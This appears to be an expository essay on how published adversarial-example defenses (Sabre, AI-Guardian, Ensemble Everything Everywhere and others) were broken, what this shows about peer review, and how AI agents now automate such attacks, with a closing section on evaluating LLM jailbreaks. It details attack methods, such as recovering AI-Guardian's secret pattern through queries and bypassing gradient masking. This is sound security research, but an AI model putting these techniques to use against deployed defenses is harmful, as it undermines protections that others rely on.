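Carlini argues that the reviewers at the IEEE symposium could have rejected the Sabre paper without running its code, because its figures showed accuracies that no classifier can reach. He compares a claim of near-perfect robustness to a claimed proof about P and NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. A reviewer from another field couldn't check the proof but would know to call in an expert. Carlini thinks near-perfect robustness deserves the same suspicion, because so many earlier claims of it have turned out to be false.

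*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* suggests one reason reviewers accept such papers anyway: a claim of near-perfect accuracy is more tempting than one of marginal improvement. If so, reviewers may even favor bad evaluations, because a weak attack makes a defense look better.

Carlini acknowledges that the reviewers and program chairs are volunteers, who may receive a stack of papers to review just after spending two months on their own papers. Carlini thinks they either lacked the knowledge to do the job or were too overworked to use it. Several people Carlini respects advised against making the criticism public.

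In the blog post, Carlini also makes a standing offer of dinner to anyone who breaks the next such defense at one of four leading security conferences and sends in the attack before Carlini's own is online. Carlini believes that hundreds of people now have the skills to do this, and finds it strange that so few try. The offer might lead people to break defenses sooner, but still only after a conference had accepted the paper.

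The case is convincing evidence about Sabre but weaker evidence about peer review in general, because nobody outside the committee knows how many flawed defenses the same reviewers rejected.

### AI-Guardian, one year earlier

The same symposium had accepted a similar paper in 2023, in which Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen presented AI-Guardian, a defense with a claimed robustness of 98%. Carlini broke it completely in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023).

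The 2023 paper's figures were even stranger than Sabre's. They showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5, according to the blog post, or 2.0, according to the paper. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1.0 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. On MNIST, one attack succeeded on 20% of images at a bound of 0.75 but on fewer than 10% at 1.0, even though the larger bound allows every change the smaller one does. In another figure, attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, where nearly all of an MNIST digit lies, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

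Unlike Sabre, AI-Guardian relied on a secret. The defender covers certain pixels with a secret pattern and trains the classifier to give a different label when the pattern is present, according to a secret reshuffling of the classes. To classify an image, the defender adds the pattern, runs the classifier and reverses the reshuffling. The attacker knows the classifier and can query the defended system, but doesn't know the secrets. Carlini recovered all of them:

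1. **The covered pixels.** Carlini changed one pixel at a time and queried the defended system. If the output stayed exactly the same, the pattern covered that pixel. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so this takes 785 queries, including one for the starting image.
2. **The reshuffling.** If the classifier has learned to answer "7" for a 3 that carries the pattern, small changes that turn 3s into 7s are unusually easy to find. Carlini took the easiest target for each class.
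3. **The pattern.** Carlini adjusted a guess by gradient descent until the classifier gave the same outputs with the guess as the defended system gave with the real pattern.

When the secrets were known, an attack at a bound of 0.25 reduced the official model's accuracy to 0%. It also made the model assign 92% of the images to a class Carlini had picked in advance. The designers acknowledged that the attack works.

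Carlini's 2023 paper on AI-Guardian urged the research community, and especially the conference that had accepted AI-Guardian, to develop better review processes. The same conference accepted Sabre the next year. But Carlini had chosen AI-Guardian because it was accepted and obviously insecure, so the two cases can't show how often insecure defenses pass review.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence of how widespread the problem is. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas, and reported on every defense they initially chose. The sample was not random, but they broke all thirteen, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond one symposium.

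The share of defense papers that tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The study also shows that reviewers need to do more than check whether a paper includes such an attack. Almost all of the thirteen defenses would have passed that check, but many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without changing it to suit their own. A reviewer therefore has to ask which part of the defense is supposed to stop attacks, and what the designers did to get around that part.

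The aftermath was calmer than in the Sabre case. All thirteen teams had released their code or supplied it on request. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't reply.

Carlini co-wrote the 2020 study and several others discussed below, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. This matters less than it would in most fields, because anyone with the model can check an adversarial example.

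### Code that differs from the paper

Reviewers can't judge a component that the description of a defense leaves out. An omission also misleads anyone who later tests the defense. A reader who believed Sabre was end-to-end differentiable would have attacked version 2 with plain PGD. The undescribed rounding would have reversed every step, and the reader might well have reported that an independent test had confirmed Sabre's robustness.

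The repeated revisions caused a different problem. Diallo and Patras wrote each new version of Sabre after seeing the attack on the previous one, so resistance to that attack would have been poor evidence of robustness. Testing each new version required a new attack designed for it, and this cycle can continue for as long as the designers keep promising another fix.

Designers could end the cycle by publishing final code and a trained model with the paper, and by treating any later version as a new defense to be evaluated separately. Carlini similarly asks that research code match the experiments and not change in major ways afterwards. By that standard, the test of Sabre ended with version 1, which had 0% accuracy.

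A frozen copy of the code would also have shown which version produced the published results. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Diallo and Patras said that version 4 accurately reflected the original experiments. Their paper had reported 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but version 4 gave 100%. The changes had also broken the MNIST model, which classified only 10% of unaltered images correctly.

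Carlini also reports that Diallo and Patras said privately that Sabre was meant to resist only the attacks in the paper, not future ones. A single test could settle that claim, but the claim would be of little use for security because real attackers can read the paper and try a different attack.

### A defense with plausible figures

Flaws in an evaluation are easier for reviewers to spot when it reports impossible numbers, but many flawed evaluations don't. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported high but believable accuracies for a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, including under AutoAttack. They also showed that when an attacker changed a blank image to push it toward the class "cat", the result had catlike features, as is often the case with robust models. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann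 and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking.

The defense copies an image at several resolutions, adds random noise and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A function called CrossMax then combines the predictions. Zhang and colleagues applied two existing tests:

- **A plot of the loss.** They chose one direction d₁ that led from an image x toward an adversarial example and a random direction d₂ at right angles to it. They then plotted the loss at x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ for many values of a and b. The surface was full of spikes, so the gradient at any one point was a poor guide. It became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed, which showed that the randomness was a major cause.
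- **A test with planted adversarial examples.** Following a method by Zimmermann and colleagues, they retrained the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed every time. The attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of these tests.

The second test is especially useful to reviewers because it can show that an attack is weak before anyone knows why. It would probably have caught the faulty attacks on Sabre too.

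Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built against a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
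| The same, with more averaging, another loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The evaluation used only 100 images, but the drop in accuracy is far too large for the small sample to matter. The biggest single improvement to the PGD attack on CIFAR-10 came from leaving out CrossMax, a component of the defense, while building the attack. Leaving out a component in the same way broke version 3 of Sabre.

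The evaluators also made a serious mistake. In their first report, they used an attack with several stages, and each stage measured its bound from the output of the previous one, so the total change grew to ten times the allowed limit. Fort found the bug. For the corrected attack, the evaluators saved the altered images to disk and had a separate program check them against the original defense. Designers and attackers can both use this kind of check, which Diallo and Patras declined to make on Carlini's examples.

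### Weak copies of strong attacks

The code that researchers download can be faulty even for a well-known attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks. For each network, they combined the results of all the attacks into a curve showing the lowest known accuracy at each perturbation size. They scored each attack by how closely its own curve matched this one, with 100% meaning a perfect match.

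On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A reviewer therefore learns fairly little from an attack's name without knowing the library and the settings.

A recent preprocessor defense shows both better practice and a remaining weakness. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to an image and then smooth it with edge-preserving filters. With adversarial training, their largest model had 74.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a variant of the attack for randomized defenses.

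They also tested the method with FGSM, self-adjusting PGD, PGD with averaged gradients and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Unlike Diallo and Patras, they also designed an attack for their own defense. It computes gradients through the filters but leaves out the noise. Their preprocessor still helped under this attack, but its extra advantage at large perturbations disappeared. They suspect that gradient masking had caused that advantage.

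The weakness is in the attack settings. The custom attack ran for at most 10 steps, and the gradient-averaging attack ran for 50 steps but averaged over only two random draws. Zhang and colleagues averaged over up to 100 draws, and even their plain PGD attack ran for 500 steps. In a test without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 36.5% under 10 steps of self-adjusting PGD to 18.9% under the 50-step attack with averaging. The published accuracies may therefore fall further under a more thorough attack, though adversarial training should preserve much of them.

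### Automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Three years later, Carlini used GPT-4 to write all the code for his attack on AI-Guardian, but he supplied the ideas and thought writing the code by hand would have been faster.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave the whole job to AI agents. An agent receives the code of a defense, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defense. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The agents work through four steps, and the counts show how many of the 51 real implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, completed at each:

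1. **Forward pass (31).** The agent gets the defense to run, with an image going in and class scores coming out.
2. **Usable gradient (22).** It makes every operation differentiable, replacing parts such as rounding where necessary.
3. **FGSM (13).** It takes a single step to check that the gradient leads toward adversarial examples. In one failed case, the agent had written a substitute gradient that merely added up the pixels.
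4. **PGD (11).** It repeats the step to produce the final images.

The third step is a check that would have exposed the reversed gradient in version 2 of Sabre.

The benchmark includes three versions of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% on the original and from 87.9% to 18.6% on version 3. With extended reasoning, the same model only reduced accuracy on the original to 98.9%. No agent broke version 2, where the best attack lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.2%. The clean accuracy of 99.4% suggests an MNIST model. Carlini's own attack on version 2 left accuracy at about 79% on MNIST, which would not count as a break either.

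The agents may have seen Carlini's published attacks during training. If so, this probably helped them less than one might expect, since giving agents the relevant attack papers did not raise their success rate much.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their best group of agents together broke 87% of the simplified defenses and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. Agents probably can't get a perfect score, because the collection includes adversarially trained networks that keep more than half their accuracy under the strongest known attacks.

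These scores date from 2025, and agents have improved quickly since. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested agents on a different task, turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and the best agent solved 157 cases within a two-hour limit. That result suggests that the 2025 scores underestimate what current agents can do, though it can't be converted into a score on adversarial examples.

In the earlier tests, attacking a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a conference could easily afford to run an agent on every submission. If the agent broke a defense, reviewers could check the altered images in minutes. A failed attack would be only weak evidence that a defense works, because the 2025 agents barely reduced the accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which people had already broken.

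### Language models

Every test described so far relies on clear definitions of a successful attack and of the changes an attacker may make. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) that research on language models no longer has either.

Their main example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the output. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defense that filters outputs much as the judge does can also get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks the judge misses.

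Researchers also rarely limit what the attacker may write, and some let the attacker retrain the model. Without a limit, it isn't clear what should count as an attack, since a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful text. Reviewers of such work can't use an argument like the solid-gray one, which needs both a correct label and a limit on the attacker. They also may not be able to repeat the experiment, because companies update their models without notice.

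Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that jailbreaks may be an easier problem than adversarial images. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, so the right answer depends on the input. A language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the user writes. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Judging jailbreaks doesn't require a correct label for every input, but someone still has to decide whether a set of harmless answers adds up to a harmful one.

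Rando and colleagues recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding focus on narrower problems with formal definitions, like the one the perturbation bound provided for images. They mention limiting a jailbreak to a prefix of fixed length as one possibility. This would leave out many real attacks but let researchers compare defenses under the same conditions.
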